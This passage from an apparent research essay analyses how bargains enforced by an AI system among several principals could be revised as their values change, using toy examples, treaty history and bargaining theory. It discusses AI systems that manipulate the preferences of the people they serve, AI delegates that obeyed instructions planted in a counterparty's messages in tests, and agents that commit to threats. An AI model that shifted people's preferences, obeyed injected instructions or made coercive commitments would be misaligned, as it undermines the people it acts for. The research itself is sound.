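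Half of all national constitutions last no longer than 19 years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. In *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), the University of Illinois reported early results from the same project, with average lifespans of 32 years in western Europe and about 10 in Africa. Ginsburg and Melton counted only 14 constitutions out of about 900 that had reached 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

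These deaths are weak evidence of how quickly values change. In an earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins and colleagues found that wars and other crises destabilize constitutions, and they treated ambitious leaders as a principal threat. The lifespans don't measure the time between revisions either, because countries often amend a constitution without replacing it.

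In the data, human agreements with no end date usually last until a crisis weakens them or somebody becomes strong enough to replace them. An AI system that could enforce a bargain against all its principals would prevent them from replacing it. Replacing a constitution by force is a bad way to correct it, but people living under such a system would have no way to correct outdated terms.

As the US Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Polar Prospects* (1989), the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 runs indefinitely, but from 1991, thirty years after it took effect, any of the states that take part in its decisions could call a conference to review it. Forethought suggests that these states wanted the review provision partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and that the provision arguably made the treaty possible.

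No party called the conference when the date came, but the date still influenced them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that people exaggerated the date's importance, but saw some value, for appearances' sake, in having a mining agreement in place before 1991. The parties had negotiated one by then. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, Australia, joined by France, decided not to bring it into force and pushed for a protocol that banned mining. In June 1991 a British minister told Parliament that the parties had agreed on much of the text but that the United States wanted more time to consider how the ban could be amended (Hansard, 1991). They adopted the protocol that October. Soon afterwards, Aurora's *Antarctic nations reaffirm Treaty after 30 years* (1991) recorded a formal declaration of support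 for the treaty by 40 member nations.

If the talks had failed, the treaty would have remained in force, so no party could gain by letting the date pass. This is a single case, in a place where nobody was mining and no state could win everything, but it suggests that a review date can get parties to deal with a dispute without the risks of an expiry date.

A review date is easy to confuse with an expiry date. Under the Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, removing the mining ban before 2048 requires the agreement of every consultative party, and from 2048 any of them may request a review. Journalists have often reported that the ban "expires" that year. The treaty parties adopted a resolution in 2016 partly in response to these reports, according to Maritime Professional. Principals who misread a review date in the same way might start preparing for an open contest that won't happen.

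### The race before expiry

Forethought considers a deal between great powers that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years or so, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. A limited deal is less risky for governments that don't know how their values will change, but Forethought raises two objections. One is that a party that has become stronger by the end of the term can dictate much of the next deal. If the deal between the United States and China lapsed when the United States had a 90 per cent chance of winning, China would accept anything above about 2.5 units, compared with the 5,000 it had received under an even split. Most of the gains from making a deal while the odds were even would disappear.

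The other objection is that both sides know this in advance, so they may spend the last years of the term competing for the stronger position, and the deal may collapse before the term ends.

A party that expects to become stronger has the opposite worry. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that such a state gives something up when it accepts terms that make it harder to leave. According to Koremenos, Brazil and Colombia wanted the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 to fix export quotas that reflected their dominance, while African producers with fast-growing output wanted room to expand. She argues that the dispute would have been intractable without an end date for the agreement. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

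So renegotiation after a shift in power can keep cooperation going. But Brazil lost less than nine percentage points over two decades, and no coffee exporter was about to take the whole market. Forethought's objections are much more serious when one party could end up with nearly everything. Koremenos's 2001 model doesn't settle the matter. According to reading notes on *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), renegotiation in that model takes account of what the parties have learned but not of changes in their bargaining power.

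Overlapping terms would make any one date less important. It would be better to divide them by years than by subject, because reopening one subject at a time separates things that the delegates need to trade, as yearly bargaining did for Ann and Ben. Every two years, for example, the delegates could set the terms on all subjects for a two-year period that begins eight years later. A principal who was strong at one round would then win only two years of better terms, and the delegates would bargain before anyone knew which principals would be strong when the terms applied.

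The disadvantage is that the terms would be eight years old when they took effect and ten years old when they ended. With *k* at 0.25, the average loss from outdated terms would be 2.25 a year, more than double the total loss under the best fixed interval. Overlapping terms also don't help much against a lasting lead, since the stronger party would win each period.

Unannounced dates would make it harder to prepare for a round. The system could draw lots every day, with the same small chance of a round each time, so that a round never seemed especially close. But some terms would then last much longer than intended, and in the model the average loss from outdated terms rises from *kT*/2 to *kT* a year. Random dates are therefore worthwhile only if they cut the combined loss from the round and the manoeuvring by more than half. They might do this where manoeuvring comes in a short burst, such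 as a campaign to influence survey answers just before the delegates are updated. Rivals competing for a lasting advantage such as military power would more likely race all the time.

Automatic extension keeps the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones, so a stronger party gains nothing by waiting for the term to end. This protection depends on commitment, because a party that can leave doesn't need to wait. Harstad also prefers extension to expiry. In his version, countries begin with stricter emission limits than any of them will want to keep. Investing in renewable energy makes those limits easier for a country to meet, which strengthens its position in the next round and gives it a good reason to invest. All the countries still want to renegotiate, because looser limits will suit everyone better.

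The old terms in a simulated bargain would not usually have that last feature. If only Ann's values change, Ben has no reason to give up the old division. He can refuse every proposal, and the extension then becomes permanent, much as Jefferson feared. A designer could borrow Harstad's idea by having the system hold back a small and growing share of what it controls until the delegates agree. Ben would then lose more from stalling than Ann would, because he gets more from the old terms. Both would end up with less if they never agreed.

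## Finding out what people now want and which changes count

Whatever triggers a new round of bargaining, the delegates need up-to-date models of their principals. If Ben has reversed his priorities but his delegate still values domain 1 at 1 and domain 2 at 3, the new bargain will reproduce the old terms. Somebody has to ask Ben again, work out whether a different answer reflects a real change in his preferences, and decide whether his delegate should act on it.

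### Asking again

People often answer the same question differently within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of dependent children and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session contained 60 of these choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. Over periods of up to two weeks, 404 people gave usable answers in at least three sessions. They changed their answers to the repeated questions between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

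A system that treats every changed answer as a changed preference will report many changes that haven't happened. Suppose Ben answers 20 questions that set domain 1 against domain 2, and has a one in ten chance of changing each answer even if his values stay the same. The chance that he changes six or more is then about 1.1 per cent. If the system treats six changes as a reversal, and one person in a hundred has really reversed, slightly more than half of the people it flags won't have changed, even if it catches everyone who has. Asking the flagged people again a few weeks later would cut the false cases to about one in 80 of those flagged both times, provided that a person's errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Repeating questions within a session also helps, because if Ben contradicts himself as often within an hour as he does over a year, his answers are no evidence that his values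 have changed.

A consistent difference may still be due to new information. Ben might choose domain 1 only because he has learned that domain 2 is worthless, in which case his delegate needs that information but can keep the same values. An interviewer can ask him to choose again as if domain 2 worked the way he once believed. If he goes back to domain 2, his values probably haven't changed.

The hardest part is finding out why someone's values appear to have changed. Nearly half of the participants in the kidney study belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A delegate should ignore the effects of tiredness and follow a considered view, but tiredness and a considered view produce the same pattern of choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot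 tell them apart from choices alone and also need to collect people's reasons.

### Whose wishes should govern

Suppose the interviewer establishes that Ben really has reversed his priorities, so that he now values domain 1 at 3 and domain 2 at 1, as Ann does. The new terms will last ten years. Ben's delegate could bargain for him as he is now, as he will be during those ten years, as he was when he first agreed, or for some mixture. With the fallback still at 0, a new Nash bargain would give these results:

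| Whose values the delegate uses | Value of domains 1 and 2 | Ben's share | Worth to Ben now | Worth to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben now | 3 and 1 | A third of domain 1, all of domain 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben in year 0 | 1 and 3 | All of domain 2 | 1 | 3 |
| An even mixture | 2 and 2 | All of domain 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Three-quarters Ben now, one quarter Ben in year 0 | 2.5 and 1.5 | A fifth of domain 1, all of domain 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

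The case for following Ben's present wishes is that only the present Ben can answer questions or object to the result. A delegate that overrules him claims to know better than he does what he should want. But his present wishes may not last, and the terms will bind him for ten years. The economist Thomas Schelling points out in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) that bystanders are expected to stop a drunk person from giving away all their money or joining the foreign legion.

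In what Schelling calls the normal case, people want their later preferences to decide what happens later. Someone who books a skiing holiday in summer tries to choose what they will enjoy in winter. On this view, Ben's delegate should forecast what he will want over the next ten years, when he will be living with the terms. If it thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that his new priorities will last and a 25 per cent chance that he will return to the old ones, its expected values are 2.5 and 1.5, which gives the last row of the table.

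This works only if a person's earlier and later selves are not in conflict. Schelling also describes a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to stay up watching a film. He can predict his later preference, but he wants to frustrate it. Bystanders usually find it easy to choose a side in such cases. In the film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg, although he begs them not to, and nobody blames them. But Schelling warns that people who judge these conflicts are not impartial. Schelling himself writes only when he is awake, so the part of him that would rather stay in bed has no say, and people have their own stake in how others behave. Ann has such a stake, since she gets 3 if the old Ben's preferences count and 2 if the new Ben's do.

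The best-known argument for siding with the earlier self comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she may feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and that her middle-aged husband cannot release her.

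The young Russian foresaw a particular change and thought it would be a corruption. A promise that lapsed as soon as he changed would have been no use to him. But people's first ideals can be wrong, and an assistant that always served them could do a lot of harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts another of Parfit's examples, in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Ben's case for keeping his old values is weaker than the Russian's, because he never asked anyone to hold him to them. The Russian's example supports honouring explicit requests like his, perhaps for a limited time, but not ignoring every change.

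Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) argues that a person should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves, much as a group weighs those of its members. No self is then ignored completely. But averaging Ben's old and new scores requires a common scale, which Dai was trying to avoid needing between different people. Ben's preferences also don't determine how much weight each self should get. In the example, the old terms stand unless his present values get more than half the weight.

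A forecast seems the most reasonable default for a ten-year term. It gives little weight to passing moods, lets Ben move on from his old priorities, and allows exceptions for requests like the Russian's. It doesn't cancel anything he already owes Ann from an earlier swap. But it is safe only if nobody can gain by influencing what he will want.

### Preferences changed to win the bargain

Ben could gain by influencing himself. In an earlier example, he gained by falsely claiming to value domain 1 at 2.9 and domain 2 at 1.1. A perfect lie detector would stop that. But if he could make himself actually hold those values, through training or some future drug, he would get the same share. It would be worth 3.31 by his original values but only 2 by his new ones, so he would be less satisfied with it after the change.

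A 2011 forum discussion of coherent extrapolated volition, *CEV-inspired models*, identified a similar weakness in a different scheme, which scores each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then adds up everyone's scores. One participant pointed out that people could gain by no longer caring about differences at the extremes. Suppose Ben rates outcomes from 0 to 10 and the realistic ones lie between 4 and 6. The difference between 4 and 6 counts for 0.2. If he makes himself see everything below 4 as no worse than 4 and everything above 6 as no better than 6, the same difference counts for 1, so he has five times as much influence over the realistic choices.

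Choosing a better bargaining method doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), Stuart Armstrong argues that, under a few assumptions, liars can in at least some situations exploit any method that gives Pareto-optimal results, even one that specifies a fallback. The discussion under *in the pareto world liars prosper* adds that the liar has to know the other side's utility function and the available options, so designers could make lying harder by keeping the delegates' models secret until a round begins. The 2011 thread also mentions choosing at random between people's favourite outcomes, which removes the reason to lie but loses the gains from compromise.

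Another participant in *CEV-inspired models* suggested that the system should cancel any change people made because they expected it to affect the result. The system would work out what Ben would value if he had never expected his values to influence the bargain, and use those values instead.

To do this, it would need to know what Ben expected to gain from different values, how that expectation affected his choices, and how those choices changed what he wants. It can't observe any of this directly, so it would have to simulate a life Ben never lived. It would also have to decide how far back to look. One participant asked whether their children should benefit if the participant had genetically manipulated the children's values before birth. The children would have planned nothing and would sincerely hold those values, but their parent would have chosen the values for strategic reasons.

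Another version of the idea in the thread has the system work out what would have happened if everyone had believed it would choose at random. But that belief might also have changed how people voted, worked and brought up their children, and the system would have to separate those effects from the strategic ones. Mixed motives are also a problem. If Ben took up the activities of domain 1 to gain leverage and has come to love them after ten years, cancelling the change would deny him something he really wants.

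A cruder safeguard would be to count a change only after it has lasted several years, with measurements at times Ben can't predict. Until then he would still have only domain 2, worth 1.1 to him by his new values, so changing himself for leverage would be much less worthwhile. But people who have changed sincerely would have to wait just as long.

### Preferences changed by the AI system

An AI system that controls important resources for ten years will affect what people want, whether or not anyone intends it to, and it may have a motive to do so. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how a conflict between following current values and learning new ones can lead an agent to manipulate the process that selects its next values. A system carrying out the old terms could have this motive before every renegotiation. The paper also gives an example of an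 "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

Carroll and colleagues study the wider problem with a variant of the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their variant, an action can also change the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers what the person wants, believes and feels. The same event can get different scores from different cognitive states. If *s* is the state of the world, *a* the action and *t* the time step, one possible objective is to maximize the sum over time of

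*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θₜ),

in which the person scores each step as they are at that moment. Replacing θₜ with θ₀ makes the person's original self the judge of every step.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. If leaving the original Bob alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. If it scores every step by his final preferences instead, it has a reason to convert him even when it plans only one step ahead.

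Letting the original Bob judge avoids this only if he starts out uninfluenced. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and convert him again if he recovers. Asking him again periodically may not help, since a converted Bob will keep saying he wants the content. Regular rounds of bargaining have the same limitation, because a delegate that accurately reports what Ben wants will also report whatever the system has made him want.

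Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that means always leaving him alone. They also show that the same numbers can describe influence that seems good. For example, a patient who dreads exercise and learns to value it could have the same scores as Bob. A designer therefore can't determine from the mathematics alone which influence is acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change, but the difficulty remains even with that knowledge.

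*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the system's influence on people's preferences instead of trying to identify the right self. This influence is the distance between the preferences people are expected to have under the system's policy and those they would have under a baseline policy. One cap limits the influence in a single step, and another limits the total over the whole period. If Ben's value for domain 1 rises from 1 to 3 but would have risen to 2.8 under the baseline, only the difference of 0.2 counts toward the caps, so he remains free to change his own mind.

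Choosing the baseline is difficult. It is fairly easy to imagine someone's life without a film recommender. But if a system has run much of the economy for twenty years, a Ben who had lived without it would have had a different job and perhaps different friends, and it is unclear why his preferences should be the standard. Setting a new baseline at each round would keep the comparison closer to Ben's actual life. But a shift of 0.2 per round could then move him from 1 to 3 in ten rounds without any one shift looking large, so the limit on the total shift would have to carry over between rounds.

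*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a whole population, studying how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, social network structure and differences between people. The kidney study was partly a response to calls, including one from Carroll and colleagues, for data on how real people's preferences change. But its participants answered a survey with no AI trying to influence them, so it did not test how AI influence affects preferences.

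### Tests of AI delegates

A delegate that accurately understands its principal must still act on that understanding. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight language models by having them negotiate refunds, medical bills and private sales for simulated principals against a counterparty that followed fixed bargaining rules. A negotiation counted as a success only if the model reached the right outcome, kept to its principal's limit, stayed within its authority and revealed nothing confidential. The models' success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent, while a simple rule-based agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 per cent violated at least one of these duties.

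In 30 per cent of the situations, the principal raised their minimum acceptable terms at the third turn. Of the agreements reached after that, 13 per cent met the old minimum but not the new one. This was an easy update because it changed only one number, whereas a reversal like Ben's could affect almost everything the delegate asks for.

Many of the other failures came from revealing the principal's limit, which would matter less in a simulated bargain where delegates are meant to report their preferences openly. It is more worrying that the models obeyed instructions planted in the counterparty's message, such as an order to reveal identity details, in 5 to 57 per cent of cases. One delegate in a simulated bargain might plant such instructions for another.

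Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested whether delegates can form shared plans and improve them. Two models drew on a common pool of resources to complete private projects. Each could send up to five messages before they separately chose what to take, and if together they took more than the pool contained, neither scored anything. The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model could find the best joint plan on its own when it had all the information.

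Together they did worse, taking too much in 15.7 per cent of rounds. An AI judge found that a model had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 per cent of those failures, but this figure is approximate because the judge's labels agreed only moderately with human ones on a sample of 40 rounds. When a plan had worked but could have been better, the models still repeated it unchanged 29.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 40.7 per cent with the same partner throughout and 15.9 per cent when one model's memory was wiped after each round.

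Yao and colleagues then ran 120 games in which one pair of models could see each other's projects from the start. They took too much in 8.1 per cent of rounds, down from 12.3. But their rate of repeating mediocre plans rose from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent. Delegates that know exactly what everyone wants may therefore still leave poor terms in place. A designer could avoid this by having the delegates only report preferences and using ordinary software to calculate the Nash solution. The quality of the bargain would then depend mainly on how accurate and up to date those reports were.

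Neither test used real principals, more than two negotiating parties or the strongest commercial models. The biggest omission is long-term change, since the negotiations in Liu's test lasted at most ten turns, those games lasted four rounds, and the kidney study followed people for no more than two weeks. Ben's priorities might take ten years to reverse, so gradually that he never mentions it, and his delegate would have to detect the change without reading too much into every unusual remark. Researchers could test this using surveys that interview the same people over several decades. They could build a delegate from a person's first interview, tell it what has happened to the person since, and compare its predictions with the person's later answers. The surveys could also show how often a reversal like Ben's lasts for ten years. His delegate needs this information before it can make a forecast.

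## Setting the fallback and the weights for the new round

Even a perfect forecast of what Ben will want doesn't help him until the revision procedure specifies what happens if the new talks fail. If he and Ann have both reversed their priorities since the first deal, swapping domains raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3, so their delegates will agree to the swap whether failure would leave them with the old deal or with nothing.

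If only Ben's preferences have reversed, the old deal gives Ann 3 and Ben 1. Every division of the domains is worth 4 in total, so Ben can gain only what Ann loses. If the old deal is the fallback, Ann's delegate will refuse anything below 3, so Ben can't get more than 1. The equal result of 2 each in the earlier examples depended on a fallback of 0.

### Between the old deal and nothing

Call Ann's fallback *d*₁ and Ben's *d*₂. As long as the total stays at 4, the Nash product is largest when both gain the same amount over their fallbacks, so Ann gets

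(4 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

and Ben gets the rest. Suppose the fallback reflects power, and that without an agreement Ann could secure 1.5 for herself and Ben only 0.5. The formula gives Ann 2.5 and Ben 1.5. Each unit that Ann adds to her fallback at no cost to Ben's brings her half a unit in the bargain.

| If talks fail | Ann's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ann's result | Ben's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
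| The old deal continues | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Each takes what their power allows | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither gets anything | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row also describes a compromise between the other two, in which each party keeps half of what the old deal gave them. More generally, if each keeps a fraction *s*, Ann gets 2 + *s* and Ben gets 2 − *s*. A designer could start *s* at 1 and lower it by a tenth for every year without an agreement. This is one way to build the growing penalty for stalling described earlier, and it would give Ann time to adjust.

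Keeping the old deal as the fallback allows only changes that benefit everyone, and even a large change in values may not make one possible. It does if, for example, Ben now values domain 1 at 3.5 and domain 2 at 0.5. He would then give Ann all of domain 2 for about a quarter of domain 1, and she would gain too. With the old deal as the fallback, Ann would end up with about 3.29 and Ben with about 0.83. With a fallback of 0, Ann would get 2 and Ben 2.33.

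Debts such as Ben's claim to year 2 need separate treatment. An agreement can keep them in force as part of the fallback and let the rest of the old terms lapse.

### Power and threats

Ben's change in preferences has made power more valuable to both him and Ann. When they wanted different domains, with Ben's fallback at 0, the Nash solution stayed at 3 each unless Ann's fallback exceeded 2. Now that they want the same domain, even a small increase in her fallback improves her outcome. Raising it is worthwhile for Ann whenever she gives up less than half of the increase to do so. This incentive is separate from the manoeuvring that a fixed expiry date encourages.

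Ann can also gain by lowering Ben's fallback. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI agents that tell each other what they demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. Each agent may have committed to a policy on both before the talks begin. The parties therefore partly choose the fallback, and they can choose it for its effect on the bargain.

Suppose that failed talks would leave Ann and Ben with half of each domain, worth 2 to each. Ann finds a way to spoil half of what Ben would then hold, but doing so would lower her own payoff by 0.2. If her delegate can commit her to doing this, the fallbacks become 1.8 and 1, and the bargain gives her 2.4 and Ben 1.6. She gains 0.4 without having to spoil anything.

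In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor, an online writer on bargaining theory, finds this incentive in the CoCo value, a bargaining solution for parties who can pay one another. Each side names what it would do if talks failed. They then maximize their total payoff and split the surplus over that fallback equally. Each side does best by naming the action that maximizes its own payoff minus the other's, so each has a reason to invent worse ways of hurting the other. For example, if one side has an option that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, threatening to use it should bring in $500.

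Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never leaves a party worse off. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, is a counterexample. A sensible opponent swerves if a driver's car was built without a steering wheel, but if she can steer, the opponent will demand that she swerve some of the time.

The proposed remedy is a fallback in which each side takes the action it would want to take if the talks broke down, given what the other was doing. Ann would not give up 0.2 just to spoil Ben's share, so her threat drops out and each gets 2 again. Diffractor suggests letting the parties coordinate these actions through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, partly because computers can quickly find such arrangements, which are called correlated equilibria.

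Diffractor offers this as a research direction because it leaves two large problems open. First, there are usually many such equilibria and no principled way to choose a fair one. Second, with more than two parties, what any group could secure by itself depends on whether everyone else would cooperate or fight.

One reader noted that the rule gives agents an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining, though the reader didn't consider this a very strong objection. If Ann trained herself to enjoy spoiling Ben's share, spoiling it would be her honest choice and the threat would count again. The same comment thread includes a suggestion to base the fallback on what happened after past negotiations failed. That would be hard for a system nobody has built, and harder if its bargains rarely failed.

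The designer of a simulated bargain chooses the fallback, so a simpler option is to set it to 0 for everyone, however much damage each person could do. But this works only for people who can't leave. If Ann could get 2.5 by herself, a result of 2 each would give her a reason to break the agreement. Entering 2.5 as her fallback and 0 as Ben's would give her 3.25 and Ben 0.75. The designer could instead calculate the equal result first and then raise Ann's share just enough to keep her, which gives her 2.5 and Ben 1.5.

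This smaller concession removes the reward for modest increases in power, since nothing changes until Ann's alternative passes 2. But above 2, each unit added to her alternative gains her a whole unit instead of half. So the rule discourages people from seeking power when they are far from being able to leave and encourages them when they are close, and somebody would still have to stop the strongest principals from reaching that point.

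### What the first contract controls

An old deal with no force also discourages useful work. In what economists call hold-up, one party makes an investment that pays off mainly within a relationship, and the other then uses renegotiation to take part of the return. Kultti (2005), in *FDPE IO-THEORY PART 2*, describes the standard case, in which a buyer and a seller are locked into dealing with each other. Each can see what the other has invested, but neither can prove it in court.

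Ben faces the same problem if he can spend 1.2 to make domain 2 worth 2 more to whoever controls it. The total would rise from 4 to 6. Under a fallback of 0, a new round would give each of them 3, leaving Ben with 1.8 after subtracting the 1.2 he spent. He would get 2 by doing nothing, so he doesn't invest, although the improvement is worth more than it costs. With the old deal as the fallback, he keeps the whole improvement, so investing leaves him with 1.8 and doing nothing leaves him with 1.

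The first contract can do better than either of these. In *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information* (1994), Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey show that efficient investment and good risk-sharing are typically possible if that contract sets what happens when later talks break down and gives one party all the bargaining power. Contracts can do this by requiring performance of the original terms and penalizing delay, for example with a deposit that earns no interest until the parties settle.

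In the example, the contract could guarantee Ann 2 if talks fail and let Ben's delegate make a single final offer. Ann would get 2 either way. Ben would get 2 without the improvement and 4 with it, or 2.8 after paying for it, so he would invest. The result is as equal as that of a fresh bargain if nobody invests, and Ben keeps the full return if he does. But the split depends heavily on the guarantee, and if the designer had set it at 0, Ben could have taken everything.

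A contract also can't stop its parties from agreeing to cancel it and negotiate another. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, conclude that this severely limits the terms for revision that a contract can usefully contain. A contract is renegotiation-proof if no situation it covers would make all the parties prefer different terms. The reason to look for such contracts, according to Kultti's notes, is that parties who can foresee what they would renegotiate to can write that result into the contract from the start.

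Ann and Ben's first deal is renegotiation-proof if only Ben's preferences reverse, because no other division suits both of them. It isn't renegotiation-proof if both their preferences reverse, but adding a term that requires them to swap in that case would fix this. A renegotiation-proof deal therefore wastes nothing, but it can still leave Ben with 1 while Ann has 3.

Penalties also tend to fail the test. Suppose the agreement requires the system to shut down both domains for a year if either Ann or Ben breaks it. Once one of them has broken it, both would rather cancel the shutdown, and if they can foresee this, the penalty deters neither of them. The penalty works only if the system refuses to cancel the shutdown even when both ask.

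### Conditional clauses between delegates

Commitments that nobody can cancel are dangerous when delegates make them against each other. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify the other's actions, both may lock in the demand before either finds out what the other has done. A promise to back down if the demands conflict might not help, since the other side could exploit it by demanding more.

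A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed the idea for people who send representatives to play a game on their behalf. These people jointly change their representatives' instructions, without having to predict how the representatives would have played.

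DiGiovanni, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives an example close to a simulated bargain. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI, and each submits a program to do it. One program demands a 50 per cent share whatever happens. The other demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if refused. Together they produce the doomsday. Each agent could have added a renegotiation clause, which works as follows:

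1. The program checks whether the other program has such a clause too. If it doesn't, the program follows its original strategy.
2. If it does, the program works out what the two original strategies would lead to.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both clauses propose the same improvement, the programs carry out the improvement. Otherwise the original outcome stands.

In the example, the proposal in both clauses is that each agent try to take over without a doomsday device. The demands are still 50 and 80 per cent, and the two sides still fight. This is not a good outcome, but it is better for both than the alternative.

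DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) concluded in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each party would want such a clause for its own sake and would prefer to accept improvements at least up to a minimum. Each party's minimum is the least it would get in any outcome that wastes nothing. *Update for readers*, an online summary of the paper, gives the example of two nations disputing a territory worth 100. A war would do 50 worth of damage to each. Without waste, the worst either nation can do is give up the whole territory and get 0, so the clauses would protect both from ending up at −50.

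The argument has a gap, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with finding. It assumes that a party offering the improved fallback won't face harder bargaining as a result. But the paper's algorithm makes the offer to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively it bargains. A nation that expects to get 0 instead of −50 after a refusal has less to lose by demanding everything. DiGiovanni now says that the algorithm invites exploitation and needs reworking.

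The proposed repair is to make the offer only if the other side doesn't respond to it by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks this is probably straightforward but hasn't confirmed it formally. An earlier copy of *Update for readers* called the required assumptions about beliefs "mild", but the July 2026 version calls them "arguably strong".

Even a repaired clause could tempt a delegate to demand more, since failure would be less bad for it. DiGiovanni considers requiring a delegate to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused the clause. The designers of a simulated bargain could test this by running each delegate once with the clause accepted and once with it refused, then comparing its demands. *Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of its work, adds two other obstacles: using a clause may affect how aggressive a party appears, and the parties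 may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

Another version doesn't require anyone to inspect the delegates' programs. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), the parties play a "token game" by writing their moves on paper. They commit in advance to turn each result into particular real actions, and outsiders can check afterwards that they did. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the parties.

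One of their examples is a game of Chicken in which both players get −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The token version moves every payoff halfway towards 5, to −2, 4, 3 and 5. The players have the same choices and the differences between payoffs stay in proportion, so they have no obvious reason to play differently, and no result is worse for either player. The extra value comes mainly from an outcome worth 8 to one player and 0 to the other. The second player would normally never allow it, but will if the first pays them part of the 8. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made such improvements substantially more frequent and larger.

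These methods appeal to rivals because they don't require agreement on what is fair. For the same reason, they do little for Ben. They could stop a deadlock from destroying the domains, but the guaranteed minimum in his dispute with Ann is 0, and he already has 1. If Ann's power gives her the better position, a safe Pareto improvement preserves that advantage.

### Frozen, equal or tied to power

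The weights raise the same question about the past and the present. If the new round reuses the old objective's weights and maximizes the weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities, equal weights give every division the same sum, because after Ben's reversal each domain is worth the same to both of them. If Ann's weight is even slightly higher, she gets both domains. The weights can settle the dispute sensibly only if they enter the Nash product as exponents. With a fallback of 0, the total of 4 is then divided in proportion to the exponents. Equal exponents give 2 each, and exponents of 3 and 1 give Ann 3 and Ben 1.

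Frozen weights give nobody a reason to seek power or recruit members, and they let people plan. But they become less justified as the facts they were based on change.

Tying the weights to current power keeps strong parties in the agreement but rewards them for getting stronger. It can also easily count their power twice. If the fallbacks are already 1.5 and 0.5 because Ann is more powerful, and her exponent is also three times Ben's, she gets three-quarters of the remaining 2 and ends up with 3, the same as if Ben had never reopened the deal. Ordinary markets weight people in a somewhat similar way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a perfectly competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare in which people who start with little have little weight.

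Equal weights require a rule for what counts as one party. If each group counts once, groups gain by splitting. For example, if Ann's side registers as two principals, a three-way division gives it 2.67 in total and leaves Ben with 1.33. Counting each person once avoids this, though it still rewards groups that grow. Counting people seems the best default for a system meant to serve everyone, with any unavoidable concession to power made openly through the fallback.

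### Lebanon's frozen shares

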